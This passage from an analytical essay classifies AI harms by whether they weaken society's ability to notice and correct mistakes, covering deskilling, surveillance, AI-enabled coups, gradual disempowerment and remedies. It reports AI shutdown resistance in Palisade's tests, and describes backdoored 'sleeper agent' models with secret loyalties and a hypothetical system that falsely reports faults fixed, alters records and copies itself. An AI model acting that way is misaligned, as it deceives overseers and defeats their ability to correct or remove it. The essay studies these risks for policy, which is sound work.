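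Over-reliance is a separate problem, because even a skilled person can accept a wrong answer. In a trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors diagnostic advice from an AI model, and planted errors in some of the advice given to half of them. Those doctors reached about 73% accuracy, against about 85% for the others, although all 44 had taken a course on using AI. The trial was small and used written cases, but it measured whether the person who is supposed to catch an error does so, which is the right measure for sorting harms. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend the same planted-error test for reviewers.

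Losing a skill reduces correction capacity when that skill is the only independent way to find out that a machine is wrong. If every hospital used the same faulty AI to read scans and no radiologist could read them unaided, a second opinion would repeat the first one's mistake, much as Horizon's faulty figures misled one court after another. By contrast, few accountants today can add long columns of figures by hand as well as their predecessors did, but company accounts are no less reliable, because anyone can check a calculator with another calculator.

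An Australian case shows how this protection can depend on a single expert. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report cited works that don't exist, and Deloitte later disclosed that it had used AI for part of it. Officials had already published the report when Christopher Rudge, a health law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book he had never heard of and attributed it to a colleague. The title was plausible enough that a reader who didn't know the field would have missed the error. Deloitte corrected the report and refunded part of its fee.

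Judges can make the same mistake. In July 2025 two federal judges in the United States withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases spotted serious errors in them. Both judges later told a Senate committee chairman that a member of their staff had used AI to draft the rulings. Both rulings had gone out before the judge's office finished its usual review, so the judge's signature did not mean that the ruling had been fully checked.

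### "How AI Destroys Institutions"

The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey combine these worries in their essay *How AI Destroys Institutions*, first posted in late 2025. They are concerned with the rule of law, universities and the free press. They think such institutions last because the people in them have recognised roles, answer to each other and can challenge how things are done. They conclude that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions", arguing that AI erodes expertise, short-circuits decisions and isolates people.

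These three effects might combine at a local newspaper, for example. A junior reporter used to learn the job by calling officials, getting things wrong and having an editor ask how she knew. Now she drafts a story from an AI summary of the council's papers, and the editor skims it because it reads well. She learns less about the council, nobody really decides whether the story is sound, and she and the editor talk less. The newspaper still comes out every week, but when the council buries a costly mistake in an appendix a few years later, neither of them knows where to look.

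This is a plausible account of slow damage, but it doesn't justify the essay's conclusion. Hartzog and Silbey reason largely from what AI systems make easy, but organisations often restrict what their tools make easy. Judges, for instance, have punished lawyers for citing invented references. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly, universities and courts will have years to work out such rules, though they will need to use that time. Trust in the press had also been falling for decades before chatbots appeared, so it is fair to ask how much of the press's present trouble AI has caused.

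AI can also help people challenge institutions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues are mostly pessimistic, but they accept that new kinds of institution may become possible if thinking and coordination become easier. Lee Castleton, the postmaster who represented himself against the Post Office in 2007 and lost, might have argued his case better with an AI model to explain the law. But it could not have given him Fujitsu's error records, and without those he would probably still have lost. AI is most useful to outsiders when the evidence is public but hard to understand.

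The loss of expertise is capacity-reducing where people can no longer check the AI's work, and there is decent but early evidence that this happens in medicine and programming. If Hartzog and Silbey's broader claim is right, the loss is also self-entrenching across whole institutions, but nobody has yet measured that. Self-entrenchment is more credible in small specialisms, like that of the toxicologists in the earlier example, if AI takes over the routine cases on which beginners used to practise.

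This harm would deserve a more serious classification if, for example, studies found that experts don't recover their skills after working without AI for a few months, or that fewer trainees each year can find planted errors, even with plenty of time. If skills return quickly, or if independently built AI systems reliably catch each other's mistakes, the harm is closer to the accountants' loss of arithmetic skills.

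## AI surveillance, seizures of power and the loss of human leverage

Losing reporters or experts mainly affects whether people notice a mistake and find its cause. Some other harms attributed to AI affect whether people can then enforce a decision to change course, if necessary by removing whoever is in charge. Until now, even the worst rulers have needed many people's help to stay in power, and those people have sometimes refused.

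### Whom a ruler needs

In March 1920, rebel troops marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, as chancellor. The army's commanders wouldn't fire on the rebels, so the elected government fled. The unions called a general strike, which stopped Berlin's trams and cut off much of its water and electricity. Senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and he gave up within five days.

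Kapp had enough soldiers to take the capital, but he also needed officials, workers and money. AI could make a future coup leader less dependent on all of them.

| Whom the ruler needs | What their refusal does | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | Nobody makes the arrests or clears the square | Cameras, software and armed drones do the work of many officers |
| Officials | Orders never get past the minister's desk | AI systems draft, approve and send out decisions |
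| Workers | Factories, trains and power stations stop | Machines keep production going during a strike |
| Taxpayers | The government runs short of money | Taxes on AI companies replace taxes on wages |

AI could make refusal less effective without replacing everyone. Suppose an illegal order needs 20 officers to carry it out, each has a 10% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the order succeeds about 12% of the time (0.9^20). If AI does the work of 17 of them, it succeeds about 73% of the time (0.9^3). Real officers watch each other, so one refusal may prompt several more, and a unit in which nobody speaks up may carry out any order.

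Refusing orders isn't always good. Kapp got into Berlin because the army refused to defend Germany's elected government. A government that relied less on its generals' consent would be safer from this kind of coup, which is a benefit as long as voters can still remove that government.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI has already weakened one of these checks comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether facial recognition helps local authorities prevent unrest. They took 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news. They also searched nearly three million government purchasing contracts and found about 28,000 between facial-recognition companies and security agencies such as the police.

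When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, the prefecture's purchases rose by about 0.2 of a standard deviation in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, so officials seem to have been reacting to it.

It is harder to find out whether the technology worked. Places with more unrest buy more of it, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. To avoid this problem, the researchers used rain, thunder and wind, which affect whether people protest and which the police can't control. If facial recognition suppresses unrest, weather that usually encourages protest should have less effect where the police already own more of the technology.

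An increase of one standard deviation in facial recognition cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, so conditions that would normally add eight incidents added only six. Where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the weather's effect fell by roughly half. Cameras without the software made no clear difference.

Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. This is early evidence that software can replace some of the officers who might refuse an order.

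The purchases also improved the technology. Two years after its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software than it otherwise would have, including products for ordinary businesses. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression therefore helped fund better tools, some of which could make later repression more effective.

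The study's main weakness is that the technology was not randomly assigned, so prefectures that bought more of it may have differed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked several possibilities and found, for example, that AI bought by schools, hospitals and other bodies outside the security services had no similar effect. Their main estimate, in its simplest version, is only weakly significant, but it becomes more significant when they adjust for differences in population. They also warn against concluding that AI is "(yet)" the main reason for China's political stability.

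The evidence since 2020 is mixed. In November 2022, after a deadly apartment fire in Ürümqi, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns despite the surveillance cameras. The police tracked down some of them through their phones. Within two weeks, the government dropped most of the restrictions. The protests may have been only part of the reason, since the virus was already spreading and the lockdowns were expensive, but surveillance hadn't kept the protesters' complaint from reaching the country's leaders.

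A Russian case shows how a court can recognise a harm and still be unable to get it corrected. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist. Police found him a week later, apparently with facial recognition, and a court fined him for demonstrating without notifying the authorities. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights. By then Russia had left the Council of Europe, the court's parent body, and nobody could make it comply.

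The technology has spread well beyond China and Russia. In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment counted at least 75 countries that used AI for surveillance, many of them democracies. In a follow-up to the Chinese study, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of unrest. The buyers' institutions tended to deteriorate at around the same time, but that doesn't show that the purchases caused the decline.

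Citizens can use similar tools. During the 2020 protests in Belarus, a software developer showed how AI could identify masked riot police. In Brazil, volunteers have used a program called Rosie to flag suspicious expense claims by members of Congress. But police can arrest the protesters they identify, while a protester who identifies a violent officer needs a prosecutor and a judge willing to act. These tools therefore help citizens and auditors most where courts already work, and less in the countries where people most need protection.

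The Chinese evidence supports calling this kind of surveillance capacity-reducing. It doesn't show that facial recognition made the government impossible to remove, because voters couldn't remove it before the cameras arrived either. In a democracy, the harm stays limited while judges can restrict the cameras and voters can elect a government that takes them down. It would become self-entrenching if ministers could use the system against the judges, reporters and opposition candidates who might help get it restricted or removed, and if the technology kept improving faster than people's ways of avoiding it. Running costs wouldn't be much of an obstacle, since the ordinary police budget covers them.

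### Seizing power with machines

A surveillance system still needs people to make arrests. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that much more capable AI could let a very small group seize power without their help, even in an established democracy. This is a projection based on three risk factors.

The first is a workforce of AI systems loyal to the person at the top. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, soldiers entered the parliament building, but enough lawmakers got inside to vote against martial law within three hours. A commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out, which he did not do. Yoon denied giving the order. If machines loyal only to the president had guarded the building, there would have been no soldiers to hesitate over his orders.

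The second is secret loyalty. Someone who controls an AI company could train its systems to behave normally in every test while secretly serving that person's interests. The army might then buy them without knowing about the loyalty. If the systems help build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on to models that no plotter has worked on.

The third is exclusive access. A few people inside a company or government might have the only systems that far exceed humans at cyberattacks, weapons design and political strategy. They could use millions of copies of these systems to plan a seizure of power, while everyone who might stop them relied on much weaker tools.

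Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to make their systems refuse to help with coups, whoever gives the order. They recommend audits for secret loyalties, and they want developers to share their most capable systems with several independent bodies. They also want governments to set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers more closely and buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

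Buying from several suppliers matters because copies of a model don't make independent decisions. Suppose copies of one model replace the 20 officers in the earlier example, and that model has a 10% chance of refusing the illegal order. The order now succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 12% when the officers decided separately. But a model that reliably refused would protect a country better than any army of humans has. That protection would depend on who trains the model and who can check it.

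Checking for secret loyalties is possible but difficult. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team without that access failed. Outside auditors would probably need the same access, which a company planning a coup would have a strong reason to refuse.

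Slow diffusion is a good objection to the scenario of a loyal AI workforce. Armies take years to buy equipment and reorganise around it. The Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of autonomous drones by August 2025 and reportedly delivered only hundreds. A president who wanted to replace the army with machines would have to go through budgets, contracts and parliamentary hearings, so opponents would have time to object. Slow diffusion is a much weaker objection to the scenario of exclusive access, because plotters inside an AI company could use a new system on the day they finished training it.

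Rivals might also stop a coup. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) maps the power that people, states, companies and AI systems have over each other. People can refuse to adopt AI or take industrial action against it, states can ban or nationalise it, and companies can limit what their own models do. A plotter would have to overcome several of these checks at once. But *The Digital Gorilla* also points out that governments have often used emergencies to bypass ordinary checks, and that AI could make the powers they gain this way more effective.

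Foreign rivals may deter a new dictator from invading his neighbours, but they seldom remove him, so they are less useful to the people living under him. Competition between countries may even make a coup easier, since a government afraid of falling behind has a reason to automate its army quickly.

A successful coup of this kind would be self-entrenching, because the plotters would gain from it, control the forces that might remove them, and need little further help to stay in power. This assumes that AI can do nearly all the work of soldiers and officials, that it obeys the plotters, that no rival has comparable systems, and that the plotters can keep the machines supplied and repaired. If AI could do only some of the work, the result would be closer to an ordinary coup. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which failed.

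### Losing leverage without a plot

People could lose the same leverage without anyone planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and markets serve people reasonably well for two reasons. First, people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Second, governments and markets do badly if they neglect the people they need as workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues think the second may matter more, and that people overlook it because it has never been absent.

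They expect AI to weaken both. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to a faster competitor that doesn't. Young people will stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and more reason to buy AI. AI companies will grow rich enough to influence laws and public opinion, and can use that influence to speed up the change. Each manager or minister may be making a sensible choice.

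Suppose a government raises 100 units a year in tax, 80 of them from workers. If half the workers strike for a month, the government loses about 3.3 units. Twenty years later, AI companies pay most of the tax and workers pay 10 units, so the same strike costs the government about 0.4. Workers have lost most of their leverage over the government, and the companies have gained a great deal.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than today but have little say in what happens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, some of whose art is flourishing although they have limited influence over the states they live in. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

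*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A survey that found people had little say over AI would establish only the first condition. To call the loss self-entrenching, an analyst would also have to show that elections, strikes and courts could no longer restore that influence. Their formal existence wouldn't show that they still could, because a parliament might keep its right to overrule an AI system long after its members could no longer understand the system's decisions.

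Jedlička (2026) makes the most direct criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, saying that such scenarios include every feedback that makes disempowerment worse and leave out those that would slow it, particularly organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same two decades later. Jedlička adds that many of the people whose jobs are at risk today are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

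This is a fair criticism, but resistance also depends on leverage. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the machine-breakers and won. Hollywood's writers did better in 2023 because the studios still needed them. They went on strike for almost five months and gained limits on the use of AI. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a similar strike would achieve less each decade, so Jedlička's examples are more reassuring about the next few years than about the long run.

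Jedlička is more convincing when he questions the claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". The European Union, China and the United States have different laws, labour markets and political systems, so he expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results. If so, people in one country could see what had happened in another and avoid it. West Germany and Japan recovered from dictatorship with the help of outsiders, and if countries adopted AI at different rates, it is more likely that some would still be able to give such help.

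Oil states are a rough test of the argument about taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues mention them as a warning. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens and can buy the loyalty of generals and the rich. But Norway found oil in 1969 and has remained a democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that greater reliance on oil didn't generally make governments more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy after the 1970s, once governments rather than foreign companies controlled the revenue.

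Economists and political scientists haven't settled this dispute, but Norway's experience suggests that a country can keep its democracy if its institutions are strong before the oil money arrives. But even Norway still needs teachers, nurses and soldiers, so oil states can't show us what would happen in a state that needed hardly anyone.

### Why earlier forecasts of permanent tyranny failed

People have predicted unshakeable dictatorships before. In 1979 the political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick argued that history gave no reason to expect radical totalitarian regimes to transform themselves. Four years later the French writer Jean-François Revel suggested in *How Democracies Perish* that democracy might be a brief interlude. By the end of 1991 the Soviet Union and the communist governments of eastern Europe had collapsed.

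Those failures are a good reason to distrust confident forecasts about AI. Many autocratic turns have also ended in recovery. But some of those regimes fell because they depended on people to enforce their rule. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. East Germany had assembled police, soldiers and factory militias to stop them, but local commanders let the march go ahead. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

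The forecasters underestimated how easily a regime can lose the people it relies on. Anyone who now predicts permanent tyranny has to show that AI would remove this weakness. Better propaganda and fear of informers didn't remove it in East Germany, and better cameras alone might not either. Machines that could replace the police at a protest march would be a bigger change.

Researchers have so far observed only modest signs of gradual disempowerment. According to figures in Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 paper, labour still received about 60% of American national income in the years before publication, as it had for over a century. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude for cases in which it might distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. It found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.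 The study distinguishes this from the permanent, structural loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but suggests the two may be linked, because employers may come to prefer people who defer too much to AI if those people get more work done.

On this evidence, gradual disempowerment is a projected capacity-reducing harm. Calling it self-entrenching requires assuming that AI can replace nearly all human work, including physical work, that citizens will fail to secure another source of power before it does, and that this will happen in every country strong enough to help the others. A large, lasting fall in labour's share of income would support the first assumption. The second would look doubtful if workers lost income but kept winning elections and taxing AI companies.

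### AI systems that nobody can switch off

Popper asked whether the governed can dismiss their government. We can likewise ask whether the people affected by an AI system that does something important, or someone acting for them, can switch it off or replace it if it goes wrong. Researchers usually call the inability to do this a loss of control, and in Popper's terms it is a loss of removability.

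An AI system could resist removal without fearing it or wanting to live. Suppose developers trained a system to run a port and move as many containers as possible. Each inspection stops the cranes for a day. If the system once avoided a stoppage by falsely reporting a fault as fixed, and scored well for it, training would have made it more likely to do so again. A more capable version might alter the maintenance records, or copy itself to another company's computers before the engineers arrived.

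These actions damage different stages of correction. The false report stops people from noticing the fault, the altered records make its cause hard to trace, and the copy means that shutting the system down no longer stops it. In the Horizon affair, by contrast, people, not the software, tried to hide the bugs, and a judge could order them to hand over their records, a power courts don't have over a system that ignores them.

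Tests have produced some evidence that AI models resist being shut down. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave AI models a set of maths problems and warned them that a script would soon shut down the computer. OpenAI's o3 model blocked the script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, since the model had also been told to finish the problems. When they specified that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade later reported that several newer models sometimes blocked a shutdown even when explicitly instructed not to.

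These experiments show that a model may interfere with its own shutdown, but not that it could succeed against engineers trying to stop it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are better evidence of what AI can do outside a laboratory, but the break-in mainly tested whether people noticed it.

An AI system can also become hard to remove even if it doesn't resist being shut down. If a hospital group has used one AI model to schedule operations, order drugs and assign staff for ten years, its managers may not dare to switch it off when they find a serious flaw, because nobody remembers how to do the work by hand and patients would die during the changeover. Collingridge would have recognised this problem, since the managers are able to switch the model off but doing so would now cause too much harm.

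The most practical objection is that AI systems need electricity, chips and repairs, all of which people control. A power company can cut off a data centre, and a rival's AI could help search for stray copies, so current systems probably could not keep running against determined opposition. The objection is weaker if machines come to run the power stations and repair the data centres, or if a government protects the system for its own benefit.

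A human coup could create that situation. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who seized power with AI would have to trust it, because they couldn't easily use other people to control it. If the system had aims of its own, it could then take power from the plotters.

An AI system can refuse to help with a coup and still let its operators shut it down at any time, just as a soldier who refuses to shoot can still hand over his weapon and accept dismissal. It is harder to decide who should be able to shut it down. A president with sole control could shut down every system that refused him and keep the ones that obeyed, but if a thousand officials had that power, one of them might shut down a hospital by mistake or for a bribe.

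If an AI system blocks a shutdown for an hour before an engineer unplugs it, the harm is at most value-destroying. The harm would be self-entrenching if nobody could switch the system off and its continued operation was a mistake. To prevent people from ever switching it off, a system would need a reason to resist, the ability to defeat everyone who tried to remove it, and a way to keep itself running afterwards. Tests have produced weak and disputed evidence of a reason to resist, and nobody has demonstrated the other two.

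## Fifth step: choose between resilience and prevention, and test the remedy too

Once an analyst has classified a harm and estimated how much damage it might do, a government with a limited budget has to decide whether to start with resilience or prevention, though most harms call for some of both.

| Kind of harm | First response | Example | Reason to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-destroying | Resilience: backups, quick repairs, lessons from each case | A cyberattack shuts a hospital for a week | Attacks arrive faster than people can investigate them |
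| Shielded | Fix the older weakness | No law makes an AI company report its system's intrusion | The harm starts to weaken institutions too |
| Capacity-reducing, above the recovery threshold | Protect correcting institutions first, and agree in advance what triggers stronger action | AI-written complaints swamp an ombudsman | The damage reaches the people who would reverse it |
| Self-entrenching | Prevention | A president buys an army of machines that obey only him | Good evidence that courts or voters could still undo it |
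| Large enough to destroy institutions | Prevention, with spare experts and equipment in a safe place | A pandemic kills a third of the population | Good evidence that survivors could rebuild quickly |

Resilience suits ordinary value-destroying harms because people learn from them. After an attack leaves a hospital without its records for a week, its staff know which backups failed, and other hospitals can test their own. Banning the AI tools that the attackers used would also take those tools away from the people who repair hospital software. Easy precautions still make sense, and nobody should leave a known flaw unpatched just to learn from an attack.

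Capacity-reducing harms are usually gradual, so each year's loss looks too small to act on. It helps to agree on a trigger for action while institutions still work well. Suppose the swamped ombudsman sends 20 serious past complaints through its AI filter every month. If fewer than 14 reach someone who can act, the office must switch off the filter and hire temporary readers, without waiting for a new decision. A filter that passes 90% of serious complaints would cause a false alarm about once in 400 months. If the pass rate fell to 60%, each monthly test would have a 75% chance of detecting the problem.

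*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends something similar for accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene. The *circuit-breakers* he proposes would act automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. If an AI system is deliberately resisting control, Gruetzemacher thinks officials should instead escalate in planned stages, because the system may adapt to each measure.

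Waiting to learn from experience is a poor plan for self-entrenching harms, because by then people may be unable to use what they've learned. Extinction is the extreme case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that rebuilding institutions can't reverse it. Dictatorship is less final, since about half of past declines in democracy were later reversed. The case for preventing it therefore depends on how bad the other half were.

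Preparation can also move a harm into a milder row of the table. Gruetzemacher separates cases where regaining control of an AI system would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible, and wants engineers to turn the impossible cases into costly ones. One way is to install a physical power cutoff that no software can override. He also expects leaders to be more willing to order a shutdown if they know society can cope with it. Similarly, the hospital group's managers, who no longer dare to switch off their scheduling model, would have less to fear if staff practised working on paper twice a year.

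### When one harm weakens several defences

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps it from killing everyone. The chance of extinction from a given risk is the chance that it gets past all three:

p = c × g × e

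Here *c* is the chance that prevention fails, *g* is the chance that response then fails, and *e* is the chance that resilience fails after that.

The same arithmetic applies to smaller harms. Suppose a factory sometimes makes a contaminated batch of medicine. An inspector should catch it before it ships. If she misses it, pharmacists and reporters should raise the alarm in time for a recall. If they fail too, hospitals should be able to treat the patients. If each layer independently fails 10% of the time, all three fail for one bad batch in a thousand.

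Now parliament passes the censorship law. Inspectors keep quiet and newspapers don't print warnings, so the first two layers each fail half the time. The hospitals still fail only 10% of the time, but 2.5% of bad batches now get past every defence (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1). That is 25 times as many as before, although the law hasn't contaminated any medicine.

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors advise comparing relative improvements. In the example, lowering the hospitals' failure rate from 10% to 5% would halve the number of batches that get through, from 25 in a thousand to 12.5. Lowering the failure rate of one damaged layer by the same five points, from 50% to 45%, would only reduce the number to 22.5. But restoring one damaged layer to its old 10% would reduce it to 5, and repealing the law would return it to 1. So an official who can make only small improvements should start with the hospitals,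 and one who can get the law repealed should do that first.

Averages can hide this danger. If the law is in force in one year out of twenty, about 2.2 bad batches in a thousand get through over the whole period, more than half of them in that one year. An analyst who multiplied the layers' average failure rates (12%, 12% and 10%) would expect only 1.4. That estimate is too low because one law can weaken two layers at once, so their failures are not independent.

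Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term *risk factors* for conditions that weaken many defences, and give the example of a regional war that makes countries less willing to cooperate. They also mention the 1977 collision of two planes on a runway in Tenerife, the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist bombing at another airport had diverted extra planes to Tenerife, where they removed a defence by blocking the taxiway that normally kept taxiing planes off the runway.

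A capacity-reducing harm is a risk factor in this sense, which is a good reason to protect correcting institutions early. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues didn't model how the layers affect each other, and they leave open whether it is better to tackle particular risks or the factors behind them. They recommend spreading money across all three layers only when the budget is fairly large. The medicine example uses invented failure rates, and real damage to inspectors and newspapers might be smaller than it assumes.

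### Thompson's objection and the three marks

The journalist Derek Thompson thinks AI may be too unusual for a strategy based mainly on resilience. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he praises the 2025 case for treating AI as a normal technology but asks what would follow if it were wrong. Cars didn't turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses, he writes, but AI systems that improve themselves might produce dangers that their developers don't expect. He thinks this risk could justify "extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

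Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied the same month in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They complain that Thompson doesn't say which restrictions he has in mind, and they offer three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It restricts people because of a harm that officials expect, before anyone has shown that it occurs.
- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
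- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

A measure can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. An emergency order banning open-weight models would have all three. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before a model's release much less extraordinary, and think it could give defenders time to prepare. They also call export controls on chips modest, though such controls do little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

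Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence for resilience comes from computer security. For years, automated tools that anyone could download for free have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, since for a while 15-year-olds could take down leading online shops. They expect that AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders again and put schools, hospitals and power grids at risk.

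This is good evidence about value-destroying harms, because the shops reopened and the police, courts and newspapers kept working throughout. It is weak evidence about a harm that would disable the people who respond. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument for resilience is therefore strongest in the first row of the table and weakest in the last two. Thompson's worry about unexpected dangers is also most serious in those last two rows.

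However, preventing a self-entrenching harm needn't be extraordinary by Kapoor and Narayanan's own standard. Suppose parliament forbids the government to buy military AI that obeys a single person. The law is precautionary, but it restricts the people who could abuse the machines, and parliament passes it in the normal way, so it has only one of the three marks of an extraordinary measure. It also leaves everyone else free to build and use AI, so it is prevention without nonproliferation. Kapoor and Narayanan had little reason to consider such a rule, because their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute explicitly excluded military AI.

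Part of the dispute is only about words. A laboratory that sells synthetic DNA can screen its orders for dangerous sequences. Kapoor and Narayanan count this as resilience, as does the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose definition of resilience includes measures that make a shock less likely. In Cotton-Barratt's scheme it would be prevention, because it stops an attack before it starts. People who disagree about restricting AI models can still agree on screening DNA orders.

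### Does resilience need the institutions it is meant to protect?

Resilience requires a lot from government. Legislators have to fund it, agencies have to cooperate, and somebody has to run the warning systems and help the hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the United States is "not great at normal policymaking," which they blame on decades of accumulating vetoes and procedures. The federal government hadn't taken concrete action even on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides of the debate support.

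This makes the strategy look circular. A country with weak institutions needs resilience most, but it needs strong institutions to become resilient. If AI also weakens the institutions, each year of delay makes the strategy harder to carry out.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best answer is that restriction also needs capable government, and for longer. Limiting nuclear weapons took an international inspectorate and decades of diplomacy, and even then countries sometimes came close to war or fought. The inspectors could monitor enriched uranium, which is hard to make, but AI has no comparable bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan say that rivals can match the leading models within months. A president can restrict AI with one signature, but would then need inspectors and foreign partners to keep the restriction working. Better policymaking, by contrast, would also help with later technologies.

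This shows that restriction doesn't avoid the problem, but a country's ability to start building resilience still depends on whether it is above its recovery threshold. In a country like the United States, many institutions can start on their own. A state legislature can protect whistleblowers without waiting for Congress, and a hospital group can buy backups without waiting for either. If one of them fails, the others can continue.

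The answer is less convincing for harms that depend on a single decision at the top. Well-prepared hospitals wouldn't stop a president with a loyal army of machines. Only a few bodies can pass rules that would, and they have to do so while the president still obeys them. So a legislature with time for only a few AI laws should probably pass these rules first and leave hospital backups to people who can arrange them without its help.

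Unilateral action might also reinforce the circle. If a president deals with each new danger by emergency order, legislators get less practice at dealing with it themselves, and voters find it harder to know whom to blame when an order fails. An emergency order that expires after six months does less of this damage, particularly if the legislature uses the time to write a proper law.

Another objection is that resilience makes the wrong people pay. Kapoor and Narayanan consider it an advantage that resilience doesn't impose costs on AI companies, but someone still has to pay for the hospital's backups. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, warn that "resilience" could become an empty buzzword, and that technology companies have used it to argue against regulation. They propose assessing what companies themselves contribute, such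 as tools that show customers when an AI agent has gone wrong. A levy on AI companies could also pay for hospital backups.

Governments that worry about falling behind other countries may be more persuaded by *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), which argues for treating resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive national strategy.

### Testing four remedies

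A remedy for AI risk usually gives somebody new powers, so it can also damage correction capacity. Before anyone adopts one, an analyst should ask whether it helps people notice mistakes, whether it makes bad rulers or faulty systems easier to remove, and whether people could still repeal it if it turned out badly.

**Incident reporting with whistleblower protection** does the most to help a society notice its mistakes. In August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models, had a new anonymous channel for insiders. Whistleblowers can follow their case and answer questions without giving a name, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Members of the public have to identify themselves, and their complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model makers. A business that builds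 products on such a model can complain about the model's maker, but a patient harmed by one of those products has no equivalent route, even though victims are often the first to notice a harm.

Companies may still hide their incidents. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that blame discourages people from creating risks but encourages them to conceal what went wrong. If a regulator would discover one hidden incident in five, the penalty for hiding an incident has to be more than five times the penalty for reporting one, or a purely selfish company will stay silent.

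Reporting alone does little for removal, because the recipient may ignore the report. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare intrusion went unread at first, and a recipient with something to hide might have ignored it permanently. Sending every report to a second body, such as a parliamentary committee, would make reports harder to ignore. This remedy is unlikely to become entrenched, since few people gain power from it and a legislature can easily repeal it. The main exception would be a government that used the reporting system to identify its critics.

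**Licensing by one agency** does more for removal. If a company needs a licence to operate a powerful model, the agency can shut the model down by withdrawing the licence. The effect on noticing is mixed, because inspectors would see records that companies now keep to themselves, but outsiders would know only what the agency published. An agency that had approved a faulty model would also share the blame, so it would have a reason to explain the faults away. The Post Office had a similar reason, since it had more to lose with every conviction.

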